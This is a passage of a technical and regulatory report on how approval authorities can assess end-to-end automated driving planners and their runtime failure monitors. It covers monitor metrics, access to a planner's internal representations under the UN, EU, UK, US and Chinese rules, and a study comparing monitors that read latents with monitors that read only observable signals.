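# What evidence regulators should require before approving automated driving planners and their runtime monitors

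## Planners, runtime monitors and the two kinds of access

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human driver. Those conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, are its operational design domain (ODD). The ADS's planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. A runtime monitor assesses, while the vehicle drives, whether the planner's current output can be trusted. If the monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle can begin a fallback, which is a manoeuvre that reduces risk, such as a controlled stop.

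Before automated vehicles go into service, an approval authority decides whether the evidence for their safety is good enough. It often has help from a technical service, an organisation that carries out tests and inspections for it. Many recent planners are large neural networks. The numbers such a network computes between its input and output, called internal representations or latents, have no labels that an inspector could read. An authority can still demand access to them, or it can rely on tests of the vehicle's behaviour and on a monitor that doesn't use them.

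### From sensor data to a trajectory

The older way to build an ADS is to divide the driving task among separate modules. Perception turns camera images and laser (lidar) returns into a list of objects and lanes, and localisation works out where the vehicle is. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. The planner then picks a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Autoware Universe and Apollo are open-source systems of this type that already run on real vehicles (Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer, 2024, *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection*).

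Each module passes the next one a message in a fixed format, which leaves out some information. A camera-based object detector, for example, typically passes on a box around each object and discards the remaining pixels. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *VAD* that this affects safety, because a planner that receives only the list of objects cannot recognise an error in that list. The fixed messages help investigators trace a fault back through the system, but not always to one module. In a track test by Kaljavesi and colleagues, a pedestrian stepped onto the road from a slightly hidden position, the modular system did not react correctly, and the safety driver took over. The researchers could not attribute the fault to any single module and presumed that several had contributed.

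An end-to-end planner is a single trained model that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory, learning perception and planning together. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the label covers very different designs. Early systems mapped a camera image straight to a steering command. Others, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), learn object detection or depth estimation as side tasks. UniAD, introduced in *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), keeps recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning but connects them with learned vectors, called queries, where a modular system would pass bounding boxes.

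VAD, short for Vectorized Autonomous Driving, shows where the latents arise. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network extracts features from the images of several cameras and projects them onto a map-like grid, the bird's-eye view.
2. From this grid VAD computes vectors for possible road users and for possible map elements. It decodes them into objects with predicted movements, and into lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings.
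3. Another vector, the ego query, stands for the vehicle itself. It takes in information from the road-user vectors and then from the map vectors.
4. A small network, the planning head, combines the result with a driving command (turn left, turn right or go straight) and, optionally, the vehicle's current state. Its output is the trajectory.

The image features, the grid and all the vectors are latents. Modular systems contain latents too, wherever a module is a neural network, but their planners receive only the decoded list. VAD's training also penalises trajectories that pass too close to other road users or the road boundary, or that depart from the lane's direction. Because these penalties apply only during training, they do not block a bad trajectory on the road, which is one reason to add a monitor.

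### From signals to a fallback

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built RiskMonitor, a monitor for planners of this type, and connected it to a brake in simulation. The process has five steps, each of which can fail while the others work. The monitor receives signals, in this case vectors from inside the planner. It computes a risk score between 0 and 1 for the planned trajectory and compares the score with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which triggers a fallback that brakes the car to a standstill at no more than 6 m/s².

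The input signals may contain too little information about the hazard. Xiong and colleagues tested four planners on recorded drives and found that between 10.6% and 20.7% of the labelled collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected.

A monitor that outputs a score learns from examples labelled "failure" or "no failure", and these labels are a proxy for harm. RiskMonitor labels a plan as a collision if another road user comes within one metre of the vehicle, so a near miss at walking pace counts the same as a high-speed impact. Scores based on a network's own confidence can be unreliable in unfamiliar scenes, where networks tend to be highly confident and wrong, as Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) warn in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*.

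Someone has to choose the monitor's alarm threshold, using some set of data. Xiong and colleagues chose the value that maximised Youden's J, the share of failures caught minus the share of harmless frames flagged. That rule weighs the two shares equally, however much worse a collision is than a needless stop. The mix of data also matters, because where hazards are rare, flagging the same share of harmless frames produces many more false alarms for every real one. In their simulated emergencies, 50.4% of the samples were positive, compared with 7.4% to 8.1% in the recorded drives.

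A correct alarm can come too late to prevent a collision. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at a constant 6 m/s² needs about 8.3 metres to stop, even with no delay, so braking after an alarm 5 metres before an obstacle would reduce the impact but not prevent it.

Stopping the car as a fallback does not remove every danger. An oncoming vehicle can still hit a stopped car, and a needless hard stop endangers the traffic behind it.

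### Missed alarms, false alarms and two summary scores

Suppose a monitor scores ten frames, a frame being one moment in a drive, and that the planner turns out to have failed in three of them. Sorted by score, they look like this:

| Frame | Risk score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Failure |
| B | 0.80 | No failure |
| C | 0.70 | Failure |
| D | 0.60 | No failure |
| E | 0.50 | No failure |
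| F | 0.40 | No failure |
| G | 0.30 | Failure |
| H | 0.20 | No failure |
| I | 0.15 | No failure |
| J | 0.05 | No failure |

With the threshold at 0.65, the monitor flags A, B and C. Frame G is a missed alarm, a failure that scored below the threshold. Frame B is a false alarm. A threshold of 0.25 would catch all three failures but would also raise four false alarms (B, D, E and F).

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the monitor scores a random failure above a random non-failure. It measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three failures and seven non-failures make 21 pairs. Frame A outranks all seven non-failures, C outranks six and G outranks three, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

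Average precision measures only the quality of the flagged frames. To calculate it, we go down the list and, at each failure, record the share of frames so far that were failures: 1/1 at A, 2/3 at C and 3/7 at G. The mean of the three is 0.70. A monitor that scored frames at random would have an average precision near the prevalence, the share of failures in the data, which is 0.30 here.

When failures become rarer, average precision can fall while AUROC stays the same. If each of the seven harmless frames occurred ten times, with the same scores, AUROC would stay at 0.76, but average precision would fall to 0.41 and the threshold of 0.65 would produce ten false alarms instead of one. For this reason, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compare average precision with prevalence. One of their definitions of failure applied to 31.37%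 of frames and another to 12.78%. An average precision of 0.35 would be close to chance under the first definition and nearly three times chance under the second.

A passenger experiences a dangerous situation as one event, though it fills several frames in a row, so Xiong and colleagues also count events. They treat an unbroken run of alarms as one alarm event, which is false if no collision label appears during it or in the following three seconds. Counted this way, even their better monitor missed about half of the collision episodes when allowed one false alarm every two minutes.

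### What a monitor can read

A monitor can draw on three sources. The most accessible is the set of observable signals: the vehicle's state, the driving command and the planned trajectory. For VAD, Advani and colleagues represent these signals with 24 numbers: nine for the state, three for the command and twelve for six waypoints over three seconds. A monitor that reads only these signals is an output-only monitor.

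The second source is an independent picture of the road. An independent checker tests the planned trajectory against what it detects with sensing separate from the planner's, so separate software alone is not enough. Kaljavesi and colleagues ran an end-to-end network beside their modular system and treated disagreement between the two as a warning. In the pedestrian incident, the network did indicate a more dangerous situation, but both systems used the same camera and lidar data, so a blinded camera would have affected both. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that monitors every trajectory its driving system proposes, which raises the same question of whether the layer has its own sensing. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' reliance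 on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial interest in that view, and the value of a separate layer still depends on what it senses for itself.

The third source is the planner's internal representations, and a monitor that reads them is a latent monitor. In VAD, the vectors that feed the planning head contain 512 numbers in total. Schotschneider and colleagues write that monitoring internal activations gives deeper insight into the causes of errors but often needs a lot of computing power.

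The choice of monitor can determine whether a planner's error is detectable. In a simple example, a car drives at 10 m/s along a city street with the command to go straight. A pedestrian stands in its lane 25 metres ahead, but the planner has not detected them and plans to continue at the same speed. Its waypoints, spaced half a second apart, are at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 metres, so the fifth is where the pedestrian is standing. The state, command and waypoints would be identical if the street were empty. An output-only monitor therefore computes the same score in both cases, and no threshold can separate them. An independent checker can raise an alarm if its own sensors detect the pedestrian. A latent monitor can do so only if the pedestrian affected the planner's internal values. The example deliberately assumes that the pedestrian has no effect on the planned trajectory. A real planner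 might slow slightly for a partly recognised shape, which would give an output-only monitor some evidence.

Some signals are hard to classify as internal or external. VAD's detected objects and lanes come from within the model, yet a person can read them and compare them with a video of the road. Guan and colleagues distinguish side tasks used only in training from interfaces that remain available while the vehicle drives, and a monitor can use only the latter. One version of RiskMonitor reads only the planner's vectors, while another also reads the decoded objects and their predicted paths. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows a driving model that passes objects and sensor embeddings, a form of latent, in parallel to its later stages. Some planners also write out their reasoning, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) evaluates monitors that compare this text with the trajectory.

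A monitor that reads the object list is no longer output-only, because the manufacturer has to open a connection into the planner, but it does not need the raw latents. An authority should record such a monitor as a separate case and ask what produced the list. If the planner did, the list repeats the planner's omissions, so in the pedestrian example it contains no pedestrian.

### Monitor access and assessor access

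What the monitor may read on the road is a separate matter from what the authority or its technical service may examine before approval. Monitor access has to work in the vehicle, many times a minute, with no knowledge of what happens next. Assessor access can take place in a laboratory, on recorded drives whose outcome everybody already knows. It can range from a look at recorded latents to the right to run the model on new scenes. The two vary independently, which gives four combinations:

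| | Assessor does not examine latents | Assessor examines latents |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor does not read latents** | The authority tests the car on a track and checks the alarms of a monitor that reads VAD's 24 observable numbers. | The car carries the same monitor, but the technical service also receives recordings of the 512 planning numbers and tests whether they would have predicted failures that the monitor missed. |
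| **Monitor reads latents** | RiskMonitor runs in the car as a sealed unit, and the authority sees only when it raises an alarm and what happens next. | The authority examines the vectors that RiskMonitor reads and checks how its score responds when they change. |

The top left-hand cell is monitor-only approval, which relies on external tests and a monitor that checks only the planner's outputs, without any examination of the planner's internal representations. A sealed latent monitor, which uses those representations, is awkward for the authority because the car's safety then depends partly on numbers that no outsider has examined.

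An authority can examine a planner's latents in testing without requiring a latent monitor on the vehicle. For the undetected pedestrian, a technical service could place a dummy in the lane, record the planner's latents, remove the dummy and record them again. A repeatable difference would mean that the planner had some information about the pedestrian that the on-board monitor could not access. If the recordings matched, a monitor reading the same latents would also have missed the pedestrian, and the manufacturer would need separate sensing to catch the hazard.

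## What approval rules let an authority see

A technical service can place a dummy in the lane and record the planner's latents only if the manufacturer cooperates or the rules let the authority compel it to. Many of those rules were new or changing in 2026. On 24 June, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum where governments agree on vehicle rules, voted for two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). They address mostly the same topics but differ in legal force.

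### What the two UN regulations ask for

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts of both texts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report, in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free of unreasonable risk. Neither text relies on a single score that every system must reach, and a briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also contrasts this approach with a single performance metric. UN News (2026) reports that the general benchmark is driving at least as well as a competent human driver.

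The manufacturer has to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for keeping the ADS safe throughout its life, and those procedures have to pass an audit. For a planner with an output-only monitor, an auditor might ask who chose the alarm threshold, what data they used, and who may change it. Good answers would show that the company works carefully, but not that the monitor catches the planner's errors.

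That claim belongs in the safety case, where the manufacturer has to support it with results. GTR 26 requires validation in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Each setting would test the monitor differently. A simulator can repeat the scene with the undetected pedestrian many times, at different speeds and in different light. A track test with a dummy shows whether the real car stops. Road driving involves few emergencies, so it mostly tests for false alarms.

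Manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible. This is harder than it looks for an output-only monitor, because the 24 numbers it reads for VAD are simple to simulate, but VAD itself works from camera images. If the simulated images differ from real ones in a way that affects the planner, its trajectories will differ from those it would produce on the road. The assessor can then learn little from the simulation about how the monitor would perform in traffic.

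An assessor can check the manufacturer's claims through confirmatory testing, which UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers. However, a UK paper of September 2026, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in sections 6 and 7 of R185 that have no specific assessment provision in section 8.

UNECE's summaries of the two regulations and their guidance mention neither a step at which an assessor examines a learned model's internal representations nor a ban on doing so. They also don't mention a duty to fit a separate runtime monitor, although they cover how the ADS must perform when something fails. The summaries may omit clauses, so an authority planning to refuse or demand access to those representations should check the wording of WP.29/2026/137, as amended by WP.29-199-07. The draft included a statement on the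 use of AI, and CLEPA and OICA, the trade bodies for suppliers and manufacturers, submitted *ADS* (2025) to clarify it.

The UN rules are unlikely to make examining latents compulsory. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, describes the rules as technology-neutral and performance-based, whereas a duty to hand over latents would apply only to certain designs. An authority can still find a particular safety case unconvincing. If the manufacturer argues that its planner recognises partly hidden pedestrians but plans badly around them, recorded latents would be relevant evidence, and the authority could ask for them without a rule that covers every planner.

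### When the UN rules take effect

The June vote did not complete the legal process for R185. The regulation falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose member countries recognise each other's approvals. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations, as keeper of the treaty, sent them the draft regulation (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them object within six months of that notice. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force on the same date, except in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it from that date.

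The six-month objection period for R185 began on 30 July 2026 and ends on 30 January 2027. Until then, no authority can grant an approval under R185. Press reports of the adoption can make the process seem complete. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the adoption to 24 June, and S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026) reported on 29 June that the forum had adopted the framework. Both are correct about the vote in WP.29, but that vote took place before the objection period began.

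GTR 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement, which includes countries such as the United States that do not use the 1958 system of mutual recognition. A favourable vote in WP.29 establishes a global technical regulation at once, but the regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so must give WP.29 its reasons in writing.

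A third text, the Guidance and Interpretation Document, explains what evidence might satisfy each requirement. GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, asked for it to go to WP.29 as an informal document in November 2026. It could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a draft from May, states that the guidance introduces no new obligations. The guidance could therefore suggest latents as one form of evidence but could not require them.

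### Documents and self-diagnosis in the European Union

The European Union (EU) already has its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). So far manufacturers have used these rules within a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds requirements for automated valet parking so that authorities can approve vehicles with this feature in unlimited numbers.

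An applicant must submit a long list of information, including the sensors, an outline of the software architecture, the acceptance criteria, the fallback strategy, and the validation results with their uncertainty. The list does not mention trained weights or latents. The closest entry is "Means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". For a rule-based planner, the manufacturer can describe the rules. An end-to-end planner's logic lies in its trained weights, so the manufacturer might describe the training process instead. An authority could reasonably ask for more under this entry, but the wording does not specify how much.

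The performance requirements come closest to requiring a runtime monitor. The ADS "shall self-diagnose faults and failures" and "shall evaluate its ability to fulfil the entire DDT" (dynamic driving task). If a failure prevents it from driving, the ADS must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the regulation's term for a fallback that stops the vehicle in a safe condition.

Under the rules' definitions, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, such as a broken camera. The rules cover missed detections separately, under operational safety, as a hazard that can arise "without system faults". On this reading, a planner whose hardware and software work as built can overlook a pedestrian without breaching the duty to diagnose its own faults.

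The regulation can also be read more broadly. It requires the ADS to respond to malfunctioning behaviour, defined as a failure or any "unintended behaviour" measured against the design intent. On this reading, overlooking a pedestrian would count as malfunctioning behaviour. The narrower reading of self-diagnosis fits the definitions better, but the duty to evaluate the ability to drive is wide enough for an authority to ask how the ADS recognises its own perception errors. Neither reading specifies the monitor's inputs, so an output-only monitor, a latent monitor and an independent checker could each form part of the answer.

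The ADS must also detect the risk of a collision and brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. This duty concerns the result, so a missed pedestrian is a problem under the regulation regardless of how the self-diagnosis clause is interpreted.

Under the regulation, a vehicle performing a minimal risk manoeuvre should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless it has suffered a severe failure. From 10 m/s, a car braking at that rate needs 12.5 metres to stop, compared with 8.3 metres at the 6 m/s² used in the RiskMonitor experiment. The same limit does not apply to emergency braking for an imminent collision, which the regulation treats separately. An assessor should therefore check which manoeuvre an alarm triggers and use the corresponding stopping distance to judge whether the alarm comes early enough.

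Under the valet parking rules, the authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require additional scenarios without looking inside the model. The vehicle may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in its path. One test checks whether the car stops for a small object placed on ramps, behind curves and in a parking space.

> **Example – The smallest relevant object**
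>
> The regulation defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking feature can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. A manufacturer could specify a standing child. Its car might stop for a dummy of that size in every position and still miss a child who is crouching. A test that used only the standing dummy would not reveal this failure. The authority could require a scenario with a crouching dummy, but only if it thought of that case. Examining the planner's latents might help it choose such scenarios.

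### Records and reports from the road

An authority can also examine a system's performance after approval. UN News reports that R185 and GTR 26 require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and report on it. Vehicles must also carry a data storage system that keeps safety-relevant data available for oversight.

The older EU regulation requires little in such a record. The ADS has to log events including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres and ADS failures. Each entry gives the position, the time, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The list does not include the planned trajectory, the monitor's risk score or any latents. If a monitor fails to raise an alarm before a crash, the log will show the crash but not whether the score was just below the threshold or close to zero. The time is recorded to the second, and a car at 10 m/s travels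 10 metres in a second, so these entries alone may not show whether an alarm came in time.

A manufacturer could record more than the minimum. An authority that wants to investigate missed alarms needs to settle what the car will record before approval, because investigators can't recover scores that the car didn't store. For an output-only monitor, the extra data is only 24 input numbers and a score for each frame. Storing VAD's 512 planning numbers as well would take more space, but would let an investigator check whether they contained a warning.

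Reporting rules may also miss some false alarms. R185 requires a report when an ADS needs to reach a mitigated risk condition, such as a safe stop, but fails to do so. The engineering association SAE's proposal *ADS* (2026) argues that the text does not require a report when the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or gets into conflicts with other traffic while stopping. If that is right, a monitor could repeatedly stop cars in a live lane for no good reason without triggering this particular report.

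The drafting group is aware of this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in July 2026 the group removed provisions about the choice of stopping place from a proposed passage of the guidance. It agreed to return in the next phase to cases where the stopping place could have contributed to a collision. Until then, an authority worried about needless stops can ask the manufacturer to report every fallback the monitor triggers, with the location and the reason. Some of the measures being discussed for in-service safety monitoring would serve the same purpose.

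### Great Britain, the United States and China

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, and a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The Act requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which was still in draft in 2026. The principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They set a standard for how the vehicle drives, and the Act's information powers determine how much the authority can find out about the system that drives it.

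The Act gives the government broad powers to issue notices requiring a responsible company to provide information, and a company that withholds safety information or gives false safety information can commit an offence. The Act does not specifically mention a planner's internal values (latents), but a general power to obtain information could plausibly cover a request for recordings of them. The company might dispute whether the request was necessary, and supplier confidentiality could complicate its response.

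The United States has no federal approval stage at which a regulator could ask for evidence. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards. NHTSA can then investigate suspected defects, demand documents and answers, inspect vehicles and order recalls. It also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These powers can give NHTSA access to more of a company's files than a type-approval checklist would, but it generally uses them once vehicles are on the road. By then the company may not have kept the internal values that would explain a crash.

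NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a docket for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open for a year. Possible chapters include the safety case, testing methods and data recording, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. Voluntary guidance could encourage manufacturers to keep latents but not require them to.

China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's session report. More detailed provisions don't necessarily give an authority access to the planner's internals, because a rule can specify many more track scenarios and still treat the planner as a black box. Access depends on whether the Chinese provisions add vehicle tests or require information about the model.

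| Regime | When the authority can ask | What it can obtain | Specific provision on latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R185, once in force** | Before approval and in service | Audit results, safety case, test results, confirmatory tests, reports | None in UNECE's summaries |
| **EU Regulation 2022/1426** | Before approval and in service | Design documents, software outline, validation results, tests | None in the information list or performance requirements |
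| **Great Britain's 2024 Act** | Before authorisation and in service | Evidence of safe and legal driving, information required by notice | None, but the general powers may be wide enough |
| **US federal law** | Mainly once vehicles are in use | Documents, answers, vehicle inspections, crash reports | None, but an investigation may be able to reach them |

### When other countries rely on one authority's assessment

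Mutual recognition under the 1958 Agreement spares manufacturers from repeating tests in every country, but most authorities therefore never assess the system themselves. During the drafting of R185, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from elsewhere. The UK replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to the same UNECE report. For a planner with an output-only monitor, one technical service might therefore examine the test data closely while authorities in other countries see little more than the result.

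Approving an ADS separately from the car could lengthen this chain. The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency presented the idea in October 2026. A supplier could then have its system assessed once for use in several types of vehicle. Their paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments as expected benefits, and information withholding and unclear legal responsibility as possible problems. A carmaker that buys a sealed planner may be unable to answer an authority's questions about the planner's latents, even if it wants to cooperate.

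A 2026 dispute in Europe over approving Tesla's driver-assistance system raised the question of who gets to see the evidence. Tesla had applied to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, for approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised). EU law allows a national authority to provisionally approve technology that existing rules do not fully cover. The approval is at first valid only in that authority's country, and other countries may accept it or wait for a decision at EU level. Their authorities therefore have to decide whether the RDW's assessment is enough or whether they need the underlying test results to reach their own view.

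Despite its name, the Tesla product is a driver assistance system, not an ADS. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers such systems, which assist a driver but never replace one. The driver must supervise and remains responsible, so the evidence must show that drivers keep paying attention as well as how the car drives. The motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people can mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones and become less attentive.

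The problem of access would be more serious for an ADS, although the dispute does not show what an authority should demand for one. Nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to correct a planner that has overlooked a pedestrian, so a country that accepts another's approval is relying on the monitor and on an assessment it may not have seen. Without repeating that assessment, it could ask the granting authority for the test scenarios, the cases in which the monitor failed to raise an alarm, and a statement of whether anyone examined the latents.

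### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

The UN drafters have begun to discuss whether end-to-end planners need rules of their own. Japan submitted a paper, ADS-22-21, for the drafting group's meeting in Sydney in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' summary credits such systems with flexible responses to traffic and lower deployment costs, because they depend less on high-definition maps. It also lists three concerns:

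- Outsiders have limited insight into how the model reaches its decisions.
- Its behaviour can be difficult to reproduce.
- Investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

Access to latents is most relevant to the first concern, though an assessor may see the values without understanding them. Reproducibility matters even to an assessor who looks only at behaviour. If the same scene can lead to different trajectories, one successful stop in front of a dummy proves little, and the technical service has to repeat the test and report how often the car fails. Root causes can be hard to trace in modular systems too, as the track test by Kaljavesi and colleagues showed.

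Japan proposes first to identify the main issues, then to discuss and organise them, including possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and finally to consider amending the regulations. It does not ask for immediate access to model internals. The Netherlands has instead suggested an audited management system for AI that would avoid product-specific tests.

End-to-end systems are already a topic for the second phase of the UN work, but the group's terms of reference could limit the outcome of Japan's proposal. They require decisions by consensus and rules that are performance-based and technology-neutral. A clause demanding latents only from end-to-end planners would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. A clause requiring every manufacturer to explain, with evidence, how its ADS detects its own perception errors would fit better. It would also cover modular systems and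 let manufacturers choose between latents, separate sensing and other evidence.

The group has until GRVA's session in January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. If R185 enters into force in early 2027, authorities could receive applications for end-to-end planners up to two years before that deadline. They would have to decide case by case whether to ask for internal evidence.

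## Whether internal representations improve failure prediction

A regulator has a stronger case for requiring access to a planner's latents if they reveal failures that the vehicle state, driving command and trajectory do not. Advani and colleagues tested this in a September 2026 preprint. They built three kinds of monitor for the planner VAD, which read its 512 planning latents, 24 numbers describing those observable signals, or both. The latents predicted failures well, but the observable numbers predicted most kinds of failure better, and adding the latents to them brought no clear improvement.

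This is direct evidence about what inputs a monitor needs, but it comes from one planner on one set of recorded drives, and its results are weakest for the failures closest to a collision.

### What incremental value means

Incremental value is the improvement in failure prediction from adding internal representations to a monitor that already has the observable signals. Information theory offers an exact definition:

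I(F; Z | S, C, T) = H(F | S, C, T) − H(F | S, C, T, Z)

Here F is whether the planner fails, Z is the latent, S is the vehicle state, C is the command and T is the planned trajectory. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about failure that remains after we know the state, command and trajectory, and the second is what remains after we also know the latent. The difference can't be negative, and it is zero if the latent adds no information about failure to what the other three provide.

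A researcher who reports only how well the latent Z predicts failure F has measured their mutual information, I(F; Z), rather than what Z adds to the observable signals. I(F; Z) can be large even when Z adds nothing, because Z may only repeat information that those signals already contain.

> **Example: Incremental value of two latents**
>
> Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames. The car is turning in 200 of them, and the planner fails in 100 of those. The car is driving straight in the other 800, and the planner fails in 40. One latent number is high whenever the car is turning. A monitor that reads only this number has an AUROC of 0.799, but the number's incremental value is zero because the planned trajectory also shows that the car is turning. A second latent number is high in two of the 40 straight-road failures and in no other frame. Nothing in the trajectory distinguishes those two frames,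 so this number adds information, but less than 0.01 bits. Adding it to the monitor raises the AUROC only to 0.807.

VAD's planning head computes the trajectory entirely from its inputs, which include the 512 latents, so we can expect the latents and the trajectory to share a lot of information. The open question is whether the latents also contain information about failure that is missing from the trajectory.

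In theory, a perfect monitor could never get worse by reading the latents too, but a real monitor can. Going from 24 inputs to 536 gives a small network many more chances to learn accidental patterns in its training data, which then mislead it on new roads. The gain measured in an experiment depends on the monitor and the amount of training data, so it can understate the information the latents contain.

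### How the VAD test worked

Advani and colleagues used nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives cut into scenes of about 20 seconds. They left VAD's trained weights unchanged and trained separate monitors on its recorded inputs, internal representations and outputs.

Neighbouring frames of a scene look much alike, so a monitor trained on one frame and tested on the next could score well by recognising the street. To prevent this, the researchers kept all frames of a scene together whenever they divided the training data. They chose all settings and thresholds using the training scenes, then scored the finished monitors on the separate validation scenes.

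They asked three questions:

1. **Do unusual latents go with failures?** The researchers averaged VAD's camera features and its bird's-eye-view grid, compressed each to 128 numbers, and fitted a statistical model to the values in the training scenes. The less probable a new frame was under this model, the higher its risk score. The score itself does not depend on examples of failure.
2. **Can a monitor learn to predict failures from latents?** Here they trained a small network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, on labelled frames.
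3. **Do latents improve a monitor that already has the observable signals?** They trained the same type of network with 24 inputs and again with 536, and compared the two on identical frames.

Detecting unusual scenes barely helped predict when VAD would fail, with failure defined as a large trajectory error or a collision. The AUROC was 0.500, which is chance level, using the camera features and 0.526 using the grid. A supervised monitor trained on the planning latents reached 0.844 on the same failures. An applicant who offers a detector of unusual scenes therefore still has to show that the planner fails in the scenes the detector flags.

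### Results for six kinds of failure

Four of the six failure definitions compare VAD's trajectory with the path the human driver took. The other two depend on whether the planned path comes too close to another road user or touches the road boundary. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Failure | Latents only | Observable signals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean error above 2 m, or a collision** | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
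| **Mean error above 2 m** | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| **Sideways error above 1 m after three seconds** | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| **Heading error above 10° in the final second** | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| **Less than 1 m from another road user** | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not given |
| **Contact with the road boundary** | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Advani and colleagues found that adding the latents produced no gain in failure prediction that they could distinguish from chance. It lowered the AUROC for four failure definitions and raised it by 0.003 for heading errors. A collision or boundary contact counts as a failure only if the human driver's path did not also produce one. When each monitor rejected the riskiest fifth of frames under the first definition, the failure rates among the remaining frames differed by only about half a percentage point.

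Whether latents appear to predict failure better than observable signals depends on which signals they are compared with. For the first definition, the latents reached 0.844, compared with 0.753 for the state and command and 0.815 for the trajectory and command. All three observable signals together reached 0.900. A manufacturer that compared its latent monitor with the vehicle state alone could truthfully report a large advantage, so an assessor should check which signals the comparison left out.

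#### Mean error depends heavily on speed

If a planner misjudges a car's speed by 10% at 15 m/s, the mean error over VAD's six waypoints is about 2.6 metres, which counts as a failure. The same 10% error at 3 m/s produces a mean error of about half a metre. A monitor can read the speed from the spacing of the waypoints, so it could score well under this definition partly by flagging fast cars.

The data are consistent with this explanation. After three seconds, 79.2% of the eligible frames had an error of more than one metre along the direction of travel, while 31.5% had a sideways error that large. If a planner's predicted position on an empty road is three metres ahead of where the human driver was, the planner fails by this measure without endangering anyone. The 0.924 figure is therefore good evidence that observable signals predict disagreement with a human driver, but much weaker evidence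 that they predict danger.

#### High scores for heading errors come from recognising turns

The latents' apparent best result was 0.910, for predicting heading errors. A monitor that used only the driving command reached 0.795, because heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Like the turning latent in the example above, it predicts errors by identifying turns. Within sharp curves, where most heading errors occur, every monitor performed close to chance.

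Sideways errors show some of the same pattern. They affected 24.7% of frames on nearly straight paths and 52.5% on strongly curved ones, where the best monitor's AUROC fell to about 0.70. A single AUROC for the whole dataset can hide this difference, so an authority should ask for separate results for straight roads and sharp curves. A monitor that predicts errors only by detecting turns will either flag most turns or miss many of the errors in them.

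#### Neither source predicts near-collisions well

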